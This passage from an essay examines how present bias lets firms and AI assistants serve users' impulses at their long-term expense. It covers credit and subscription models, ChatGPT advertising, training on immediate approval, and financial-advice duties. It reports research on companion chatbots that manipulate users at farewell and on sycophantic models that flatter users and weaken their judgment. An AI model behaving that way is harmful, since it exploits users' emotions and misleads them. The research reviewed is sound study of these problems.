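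DellaVigna and Malmendier modelled firms that design contracts around customers who mispredict their own behaviour. When the effort comes first and the benefit later, as at a gym, the firm prices each visit below cost and makes its money on the fixed fee. When the pleasure comes first, as with gambling or credit-card spending, customers use the product more than they expected to, so the firm prices each use above cost. In both cases the firm gains by making it inconvenient to leave.

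Automatic renewal works partly through procrastination. Suppose cancelling takes 2 units of effort and an unused subscription wastes 1 unit a month. A naive user with a β of 0.6 weighs cancelling next month at 0.6 × (2 + 1) = 1.8 units, which is less than the 2 units of effort needed today. They put it off, expecting to cancel then, but next month they make the same calculation and put it off again. After a year they have wasted 12 units.

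DellaVigna and Malmendier also compared the contracts that members of three American health clubs chose with how often those members went. Many who paid a flat monthly fee went so rarely that paying by the visit would have been cheaper. Some of them may still have chosen sensibly. If paying 5 at the door feels like half a unit of extra effort, the student's easy sessions fall from +0.4 to −0.1 and they attend none. A student who knows this might reasonably pay the extra 10.

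### Why competition may not help

In *Exploiting naïvete about self-control in the credit market* (2010), Heidhues and Kőszegi modelled a competitive credit market in which an honest lender doesn't win over naive borrowers. Lenders offer cheap credit to people who repay quickly and charge large penalties for delay. Naive borrowers expect to repay on time, so they borrow too much, fall behind and pay the penalties.

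Suppose each loan costs a lender 10 to provide. All customers expect to pay on time, but half of them will pay late. An honest lender charges everyone 10. Its rival charges nothing up front and a late penalty of 20, which also brings in 10 per customer on average. Every customer picks the rival, and the late payers pay twice what the honest lender charges. The rival makes no extra profit, because the late payers' penalties cover the loans of those who pay on time.

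The honest lender wins no business by warning people about the penalty, because a customer who takes the warning seriously can set up an automatic payment and borrow from the rival for nothing. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson made this argument about hidden charges in 2006. It suggests that limits on penalties may achieve more than competition does. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, banning large penalties for small delays can leave borrowers better off.

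### Two selves and one account

A company can harm present-biased users even if it wants only to make them happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with an impulsive self and a far-sighted self. The user consumes a series of items, which could be videos or a chatbot's replies. After each one, there is a probability p that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next, whatever the far-sighted self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", as with crisps. There is also a probability q that the far-sighted self still has something to gain from continuing. Until that stops, each item is worth v on average. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. A visit then has an expected value to the far-sighted self of

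(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and an expected length of 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items. The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items they consumed after they had had enough.

The company sees only the length. With W = 1, different designs might give these results:

| Design | v | q | p | Length | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
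| More worth staying for | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More tempting | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| As tempting as the user will bear | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| More tempting still | 3 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Two of these designs double the session to four items. One doubles the user's welfare and the other halves it, but the company can't tell them apart by session length. If the company keeps adding temptation, sessions grow until the user abruptly quits the product.

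Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, either it is more tempting, or it lasts longer but offers less value per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would do. Maximising engagement does little harm if nothing on offer is very tempting and everything is about equally valuable. A little temptation can even be worth having if it comes with better content, as with a tutor who is fun to talk to.

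A company could find out which situation it is in by asking users how long they had meant to stay and comparing that with how long they actually stayed. The gap between intended and actual time was the best predictor of regret in Ahmed and colleagues' study.

The model treats the far-sighted self's preferences as the user's real ones, which Rizzo and Whitman would dispute. It is also based on the assumption that the far-sighted self correctly predicts what the impulsive self will do. A naive user who thinks p is 0.7 when it is 0.85 expects each visit to be worth +1.7 but gets −1.7, and may well come back the next day. The threat of users quitting therefore restrains a company less when its users are naive.

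### How assistants make money

Each source of income rewards a company for something different:

| Source | The company earns more when users | Possible cost to users later |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Sign up and renew | They pay for help they don't use |
| Usage fees | Need more words or steps per task | They pay for padding |
| Advertising | See or click ads, or buy after clicking | They buy things they regret |
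| Shopping commission | Buy, especially expensive things | They overspend |
| Companionship | Keep talking and pay for extras | They lose time, sleep or other company |

ChatGPT earns money from subscriptions, usage fees and advertising. OpenAI began showing ads to American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Free users can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. By late August, the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, they had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

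Before launching ads, OpenAI said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would put trust before revenue. It added, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

That last promise rules out the simplest way of exploiting the impulsive self, but a company that doesn't try to maximize time spent can still pursue clicks. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or bid for results such as purchases, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system picks ads by "expected relevance and outcomes". On Monday evening, an ad for a homework-writing service might score well on both. Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, predicts that if these ads perform worse than Google's or Meta's, OpenAI will have to change its products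 until the ads do better.

In ChatGPT, the system that selects ads runs separately from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This should make it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular answer. But a company could still compare two versions of a model and choose the one whose users click on more ads. Nobody has shown that OpenAI does this, but users would find it hard to detect. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* raises the same worry about any model that a company tunes for advertising revenue.

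OpenAI has also loosened some of its limits. When its ads launched, it kept them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported that by August OpenAI was accepting some advertisers in health and finance and had changed its rules four times since March. Accepting a health advertiser is different from placing its ad beside a conversation about illness, and OpenAI's *Ad policies* still treat grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship as sensitive. In September, OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents". Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes these as chats with a business's own agent that open after a user clicks an ad. A user who moves from ChatGPT to one of these chats may forget that the business's agent is there to sell something.

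Google has been more hesitant to put ads in its Gemini app, though it has put them in its search engine's AI summaries since 2024. The app passed a billion users in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Search Engine Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defended the difference by saying that Google already knows what users want when they search. Hassabis said in January that there were no plans for ads in Gemini, but Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini* later quoted another executive as "not ruling them out". Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to personalise ads on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic, by contrast, tells Claude in its constitution not to encourage compulsive use.

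When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee on each sale and that the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT showed. Even with a neutral ranking, the company has a reason to want the sale, as an investment adviser on commission does. If the fee were 3%, OpenAI would earn £27 on the £900 phone and £1.80 on the battery. If the assistant asks whether the user would still want the phone next month, the company may lose the £27.

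### When a companion won't say goodbye

Companion apps make money from conversations through subscriptions, extras and ads, so they can lose money when a user leaves. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond to a farewell. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies per app and judged whether each was emotionally manipulative.

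The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, and 37.4% across the five. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. The audit doesn't show whether the other companies intended them. On Character.ai, for instance, users create the characters, and a possessive line may be part of the role.

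De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
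|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" before the user goes | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Curiosity kept people in the conversation after the "one more thing" reply, and enjoyment did not explain the effect of any of the replies. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. This is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by moreishness.

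An extra 82 seconds does little harm in a single case, and it is ordinary politeness to ask what the "one more thing" is. If the trick worked every night for a year, the extra time would add up to more than eight hours, but the experiments didn't test whether the effect wears off or whether people regretted staying.

### Reputation, switching and flat fees

A company that exploits its users may lose them. The farewell study supports this for crude tactics, since people said they would be more likely to quit an app whose companion grabbed them or pleaded with them. But the reply that kept people longest did not make them more likely to say they would quit. Manipulation seems to hurt a company's reputation when users notice it, which gives companies a reason to prefer subtler tactics.

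Users can also switch to another assistant in seconds, but the new one may not be better for them. If an assistant refuses to write the answers on Monday evening, the student can open a rival that will. Competition serves the student better if they choose an assistant on Sunday. A sophisticated student, who foresees Monday's temptation, would pay something that day for an assistant that will still refuse on Monday, but a naive one wouldn't. Switching also becomes harder once an assistant has years of a user's history.

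Flat subscriptions are the best reason for optimism. An extra message from a subscriber uses computing power but brings in no more money, so the company has little reason to drag out a conversation. Its most profitable subscribers may be those who use less than they paid for, such as a student who pays for ten sessions and attends four. But the company still has a reason to please people until they renew, and training on user ratings can push a model to please them even when no money is at stake.

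A company can also use a customer's long-term good as a cover for its own interests. It might sell an annual plan as a commitment to studying, or answer a request to cancel with a reminder of the customer's goals. It might present a limit on messages as a healthy break when its purpose is to save on computing. Any of these could still help someone. A good test is whether the company shows the same concern when doing so costs it money, for example by telling subscribers who never log in that they should stop paying.

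### Legal limits

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that do such harm by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. These bans probably cover a chatbot that persuades a lonely user to hand over their savings, but not one that makes a single clingy remark when a user says goodbye. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it is less clear how far this covers what a chatbot says.

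The US has no general federal law against manipulative design. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a 2010 law requires companies that sell subscriptions online to explain the terms, get consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In July 2025, a federal court struck down a stricter rule that would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without clear consent and made it hard to cancel.

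A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to remind users to take a break at least every three hours, but only if the company knows the user is a minor.

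## What training on immediate approval does to users later

A company with no ads, commissions or subscriptions could still build an assistant that favours users' present wishes, because the usual training method rewards replies that people like as soon as they read them. Experiments suggest that people like an assistant to agree with them, and that its agreement can make them less willing to apologise after a quarrel. There is much less evidence that this agreement leaves them worse off months later.

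### Learning from comparisons

Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it to behave as an assistant. A common way to do this has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same message.
2. A person picks the reply they prefer.
3. A second model, the preference model, learns from many such choices to give each reply a score, r. It predicts that people will prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).
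4. The developer adjusts the assistant so that its replies get higher scores.

Suppose the tired student asks for the answers on Monday, and the model drafts two replies. One gives the answers, and the other mentions Sunday's plan and offers to start the first problem together. If 75% of raters prefer the answers, that reply scores about 1.1 higher, and training makes the assistant more likely to give answers in future. The exam is a month away, so its result plays no part in the calculation, which can reflect at most the raters' guesses about it.

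The quality of that guess depends on who does the rating. On Monday evening the student would probably prefer the answers, so an assistant that learned from the student's own ratings would learn to serve their present bias. A paid rater isn't tired and might prefer the reminder. But the rater won't sit the exam, and a complete set of correct answers looks helpful at a glance. Developers also train assistants on examples based on their written rules, though *Who's in Charge?* describes human feedback as still central.

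### Crediting one reply with a later result

If a developer waited for the exam and rewarded the assistant according to the mark, the mark wouldn't show which replies had helped. By then the student might have exchanged 200 messages with the assistant, gone to eight lectures and had a cold. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem. Feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows, so developers tend to train on whatever signal arrives quickly and often.

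A randomised test could isolate the effect of one kind of reply. Suppose offering to start the first problem together raises students' marks by 1 point on average, and marks have a standard deviation of 15. A developer would need about 3,500 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run that test for a few kinds of reply. It could not do so for each of the many replies it uses in training, whereas a rater can compare two replies in a minute.

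### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is unjustified agreement or praise that an assistant gives because it pleases the user. Sympathy is different, since an assistant can recognise that the student is exhausted without agreeing that the exam doesn't matter. Writing the answers isn't sycophantic in itself, but telling the student that they will surely pass anyway would be if the assistant had no reason to think so.

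*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. It also reported three experiments with 2,405 people. In a live experiment from Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends than the other group did. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

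An apology is like the study session: the discomfort comes now and most of the benefit later. A present-biased person already tends to put it off, and a sycophantic assistant supplies an excuse. But the experiment measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not whether they apologised or the friendship recovered. The researchers also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have done nothing wrong, and people who apologise too readily might benefit from hearing that.

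People also choose sycophancy when they can compare it with alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

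Preference models do not necessarily reward this behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* used 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over a user's judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a standard preference model was used to select among them. Selecting more strongly for high scores did little to change the share of replies that took over the user's judgment. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, which may have offset people's preference for verdicts, but selecting with it did not correct the problem.

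### What a thumbs-up can show

Among the same study's 1.5 million ordinary conversations, about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to undermine users' judgment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with more of this potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

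An above-average rating doesn't prove harm. Someone who asks for help with a breakup message and gets a kind, clear one has to some extent handed over a personal decision, but may be right to be pleased. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked what they wanted to say.

The more worrying result comes from the few conversations in which something had visibly gone wrong. Ratings were well below average when users had sent messages the assistant wrote and then regretted it, but above average when users had come to believe something false, and in some cases acted on it. Approval fell when people noticed the damage, but people who have accepted a false belief usually don't know it is false. Similarly, a student who wrongly believes that copying out the answers has taught them the material might give a thumbs-up.

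### Following people for weeks

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% followed even the highest-stakes advice. Talking about personal problems temporarily lowered well-being, but the groups did not differ by the follow-up.

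A developer who trained only on how people felt right after the conversation would therefore have steered the assistant away from users' problems. The advice may still have been useful, since someone who followed advice about asking for a pay rise might earn more without scoring higher on a general well-being survey. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either would have done without one. It also covered only a single conversation, so it can't show what happens after a year of them.

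Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of sycophancy. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with a model had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas. The sycophantic model's users ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral model's users (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They felt almost as well understood by the model as by other people, which may have made other people seem less satisfying by comparison. They didn't spend less time with others, and their mood was no worse.

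All three models used GPT-4o, so the difference probably comes from how they responded to users' views. But the researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, and agreeing with users may do less harm in ordinary conversations.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 common services. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People also reported more social contact, with no significant change in working time, mood or wider well-being. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people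 who answered.

About 14% of the long-break group and 26% of the other group did not complete the final survey. This could distort the result if lonelier people dropped out at different rates, though the estimates stayed similar when the researchers adjusted for dropout. Participants also knew how long they had given up AI, which could have influenced how they described their loneliness. Everyone in the trial had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most are probably missing from the sample.

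Even if the effect is real, training on approval may not be the cause. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that during the break they asked family or colleagues for help instead. A candid assistant would also replace some of those conversations, for example by supplying a recipe that a user would otherwise have called their mother to get. Finding out what the training method does would require randomly assigning people to an assistant trained on immediate approval or to one trained on later outcomes, and following both groups for months, which none of these studies did.

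### Asking a model what to think

Cheng and colleagues studied people who use models as oracles. They separated requests for a verdict, such as "Was my manager unfair?", from requests for help with thinking, such as "What might affect whether the criticism was fair?", which leave the judgment to the user. They had 520 people discuss a personal decision with a partner. When people believed the partner was an AI, they asked for verdicts or ready-made decisions in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% when they believed it was a person. Both partners were actually AI models, but the ones playing humans may have written differently, so people's beliefs may not explain the whole gap.

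The researchers also analysed messages from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic model, 5.5% of those to the challenging one and 4.4% of those to the neutral one. An assistant that always argues back may therefore encourage people to defer to it about as much as one that always agrees, perhaps because both keep giving verdicts.

It is uncertain whether this use is bad for people. Someone who asks a model to choose between two restaurants loses very little. Of the 52 people who donated their chat histories, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, but 25 said they used it about the right amount.

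In a further test, the researchers showed 200 people pairs of replies, one that gave a verdict and one from a model they had trained to avoid giving one. People preferred the verdict when asked for their immediate preference, but preferred the other reply when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. A developer could therefore get a different training signal right away by asking raters a different question. The raters' answers would still be forecasts and could be wrong, but they would be about something beyond the current reply.

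### Training on later outcomes

Anderson and colleagues want providers to train and test at least one widely available mode for long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose between the concierge, collaborator and coach, and could overrule the assistant or switch modes at any time. Days or weeks later, they could answer follow-up questions about regret, clarity or progress towards a goal. Developers would first use the answers to test the mode, and train on them only after checking that the answers measured something worthwhile.

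The proposal includes three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

| Signal | In the study case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features of a single reply | Reward sympathy that doesn't slide into saying the exam is unimportant | Researchers must show that the features predict better outcomes |
| A model's prediction of the outcome | Reward a reply that raises the predicted chance of passing | The assistant may learn to exploit the predictor's errors |
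| Comparison of whole conversations | Prefer the conversation after which the student had fewer regrets | Results take weeks and are expensive to collect |

The second signal partly solves the credit-assignment problem. If a model puts the student's chance of passing at 50% before a reply and 60% after it, the reply earns a reward of 0.1. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to the final prediction minus the first one, so the assistant gets no extra reward for just keeping the student talking. But someone still has to decide which outcome the model should predict.

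Regret is a risky outcome to train on, because an assistant could reduce it either by helping the student make a better decision on Monday or by spending the next month assuring them that they made the right one, which is still sycophancy. Where possible, a developer should check what people report against something the assistant can't change by reassuring them, such as the exam mark.

### Objections to a well-being mode

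Some critics would keep immediate preference as the target, because an assistant that pursues people's long-term good could seem intrusive or moralising. Anderson and colleagues reply that they want to add a mode, not replace the default. An optional mode suits people who only want working code, but it doesn't help many of the users most at risk, because they won't turn it on. A naive student who expects to study tomorrow anyway sees no reason to switch on a coaching mode. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people chose the sycophantic model, and concluded that offering a selection of styles is unlikely to be enough. However, their participants chose after three exchanges with each model, and might have chosen differently if asked which one they would want advising them for a year.

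By default, an assistant could still stop giving unjustified agreement without relying on a theory of the good life. An assistant that falsely says an essay is excellent misinforms its user, whatever the user values. Refusing to write the essay is different, and would fit better in an opt-in mode.

Another objection is that long-term measurement would be noisy and invade people's privacy. To find out whether advice about debt worked, a company might want to see bank statements. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is hard, and ask for voluntary follow-ups that collect as little as possible. They add that the alternative is to keep training on engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives but nobody audits for long-term effects. Their reply addresses privacy better than noise. Zhao and colleagues lost a fifth of their participants within weeks despite paying them, and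 an unpaid follow-up would probably lose more. If the people who regret a decision are also the least likely to answer, the data used to train the assistant will overstate how well its advice works.

Others think developers could leave training alone and change only the product, for example by adding a menu of roles. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for quick approval would keep working against such features. Cheng and colleagues' oracle study gives some reason to doubt this, because telling a model that the user wanted to work the matter out for themselves reduced verdicts about as much as extra training did. That test examined replies rather than users' lives, but a sentence of instructions is easy enough to try first.

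### Who decides what counts as flourishing

The remaining objection is that any such mode will impose somebody's values. Anderson and colleagues respond by offering users choice, reversibility and reasons for every challenge, but admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. They don't commit to one philosophy of well-being, but a training target has to be more specific, and the questionnaires they suggest measure different things. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people judge their lives as a whole by their own standards. The PERMA Profiler separately measures positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Someone content to live alone could score well on the first and badly on the relationships part of the second, and an assistant trained to raise the relationships score might keep suggesting that they join a club.

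*Positive Alignment* lists possible judges of flourishing, and the one that best fits the position of *Who's in Charge?* is the individual. That paper treats values as "something that each person must discover for themselves", and warns that even a well-meaning assistant can disempower people by replacing their judgments with its own. Individuals seem the best judges of goals that mostly affect themselves, but they can't have the only say. A user might want to win every argument with their partner, and Anderson and colleagues would limit the pursuit of such goals by considering harm to other people.

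Communities can help their members work out what matters, but a user may want advice about leaving their community. Companies are the weakest candidates for deciding what matters because they profit more from some answers than others, yet a company makes that decision by default whenever it chooses the questionnaire.

One way to reduce the company's influence is to let users name the outcome when they switch the mode on. The student could say on Sunday that they want to pass the exam without giving up every evening, and the assistant could ask about both a month later. Many people won't name an outcome, so the developer will still need a standard measure for them. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode aims at, and a legislature could require this disclosure without choosing the aim for everyone.

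## Financial advice: fiduciary, suitability and best-interest duties

In most fields, a company can decide what its assistant should aim for, but in finance the law has long specified whose interests people who sell investment advice must put first. Those duties are a good model for keeping an assistant honest and well informed. They do much less to protect users from choices they will regret, because a client who insists after being warned can usually go ahead.

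### Three American standards

Suitability is the oldest and weakest standard. Rule 2111 of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer's investment profile, which includes age, finances, tax position, experience, goals, time horizon, need for cash and tolerance for risk.

Suppose a 45-year-old with $160,000 saved for retirement is choosing between two funds that hold the same shares. One charges 1.2% a year and pays the broker a commission. The other charges 0.1% and pays the broker nothing. Both fit the client's profile, so a broker bound only by a suitability test could recommend either, though the first costs the client an extra $1,760 a year.

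Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest, a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote for brokers, has largely replaced that test for ordinary customers. Jones Day's *Final Rule on Regulation Best Interest Now Complete* (2019) quotes the rule as requiring a broker to reasonably believe that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest and does not put the broker's interest ahead of the customer's. The broker must weigh a recommendation's costs as well as its risks and rewards, and disclose fees and conflicts in writing. A broker who recommends the more expensive fund now needs a reason other than the commission.

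The SEC declined to define "best interest". JD Supra's *Raising The Bar* explains that the phrase gets its meaning from four obligations: disclosure, care, handling conflicts of interest, and compliance procedures. The duty applies when the broker makes a recommendation, so the broker doesn't normally have to monitor the investment afterwards.

Investment advisers, whose main business is advice, owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides the duty of care into giving advice in the client's best interest, seeking good terms when trading, and advising and monitoring throughout the relationship. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. How far the fiduciary duty extends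 depends on the agreed scope of the relationship, so an adviser who manages an account for a yearly fee would have to notice if a fund stopped suiting the client, but one hired to write a single plan would not.

Clients have limited means of enforcing these standards themselves. National Law Review's *SEC Adopts New Broker-Dealer Rule Also Affecting Investment Advisers* notes that Regulation Best Interest gives customers no right to sue for violations. The SEC enforces advisers' fiduciary duty through the anti-fraud provisions of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940.

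### European and British rules

In the EU, "suitability" requires more than it did of American brokers. A firm that gives investment advice must find out what the client knows, what losses they could bear, and what they want to achieve. It must not recommend anything that doesn't fit those facts, and it must explain in writing why its advice does. When a customer orders a complex product without advice, the firm checks only whether they understand the risks. If they don't, the firm warns them and may then carry out the order. For simple products such as ordinary listed shares, it can skip that check.

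Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. This comes closer to dealing with present bias than the American rules, since a firm could foresee the harm from an app that made panic selling effortless. But the Duty still leaves decisions to customers. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes the Duty's aim as helping customers make properly informed decisions and take responsibility for them.

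Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice. Since 6 April 2026, authorised firms have been able to offer "targeted support", which the FCA describes as suggestions designed for groups of people with common characteristics. A pension provider might suggest a diversified fund to customers in their forties who hold only cash, without examining each customer's circumstances. The firm needs reasonable grounds to think the client will be better off than without the support, according to the FCA policy quoted in Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025). This test is less demanding than a best-interest duty because it compares the suggestion with no help rather than with the best available advice.

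### Robo-advisers, chatbots and trading agents

Robo-advisers, which pick and manage investments by algorithm, register as investment advisers in the US and owe the full fiduciary duty. In 2022, Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges over its robo-adviser. The SEC said Schwab had not told clients that the cash it held in their portfolios would lower their returns in most market conditions, while Schwab's bank profited from lending that cash. EU law also keeps firms responsible for suitability when they automate advice. In a 2024 statement, the European Securities and Markets Authority repeated that managers are responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

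The legal position of general chatbots is much less certain. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT will offer personalized financial advice (if you connect your bank account)*. American users can now link their bank and investment accounts to it. In *Finances in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells them that ChatGPT is "not a fiduciary" or a registered investment adviser, and that it can't make trades or change retirement contributions. Claude Personal Finance, which Anthropic launched in November, can read linked accounts but cannot move money or see investment holdings. Anthropic promises not to show ads or train on these conversations, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026). These promises remove one obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic made them voluntarily.

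A disclaimer doesn't settle a chatbot's legal status. The test in American law is whether someone is in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, and in 1985 the Supreme Court exempted publishers whose commentary is impersonal. Commentary from a chatbot that has read the user's portfolio is hardly impersonal. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), it is unresolved whether an autonomous system gives "investment advice" and, if so, whether the adviser is its developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to users.

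In Britain, Mills found that general-purpose chatbots may give highly personal recommendations outside the FCA's rules, while banks say those rules restrict them from doing the same. About 26% of people in Britain trust such tools for financial advice, though few realise they have no formal route to compensation. Within three to six months of the report, the FCA was due to review which activities its rules cover. In October, it urged AI providers to make the limits of their chatbots' guidance clearer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

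Agents can also place trades. In May 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT to a separate account, where it can trade without asking for confirmation if the customer allows it. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* tells customers that they assume all the risk and that Robinhood doesn't guarantee the suitability of anything an agent produces. Its *Put institutional power to work* says that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

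Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of Congress, and several colleagues wrote to ask the SEC whether this arrangement relieves a broker of its duties under Regulation Best Interest, and whether agents must act in the user's best interest. They warned that a model may not understand an investor's time horizon, need for cash or tolerance for risk. They asked for answers by 31 July, but *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August.

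The same letter urged the SEC to revisit a rule it had proposed in 2023 and withdrawn in June 2025. The rule would have required brokers and advisers to find any conflict in their predictive software that put the firm's interests ahead of investors', and to eliminate or neutralise it rather than just disclose it. A broker whose app had learned which alerts make customers trade more would have had to change the app. Industry critics called the definitions vague and overbroad, as Isaac, Klass and Rogers recount in *Evolving Regulatory Oversight For AI And Asset Management*. Sherman and Foster had themselves asked the SEC to explain how a firm should neutralise a conflict without withdrawing useful tools. Reviving the rule would still not stop an agent with no conflict of interest from carrying out a panicked order.

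### Selling the retirement fund today

Suppose the market falls 20% in a month, and the 45-year-old's retirement fund drops from $200,000 to $160,000. They write to their assistant, "Sell all of it today."

The assistant should first ask whether the user wants to hold cash inside the retirement account or take the money out. In the US, selling inside the account triggers no tax, but withdrawing before age 59½ usually means paying income tax and an additional 10% tax, here $16,000. The assistant should also ask when the user will need the money and whether anything has changed apart from the price. Someone who has just lost their job and has no other savings may have a good reason to sell at least part of the fund.

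It should then ask when they plan to buy back in. If the fund would grow by 6% a year and cash by 3%, a year in cash would leave the client about $14,500 poorer at 65, and staying in cash for all 20 years would leave them about $224,000 poorer. These growth rates are illustrative. If the market keeps falling, a short time in cash could save money, but a naive client who means to return "when things calm down" may keep putting it off. *When Do Investors Freak Out?* (Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 650,000 American brokerage accounts and found that about 31% of investors who panic-sold never returned to risky assets in the period covered.

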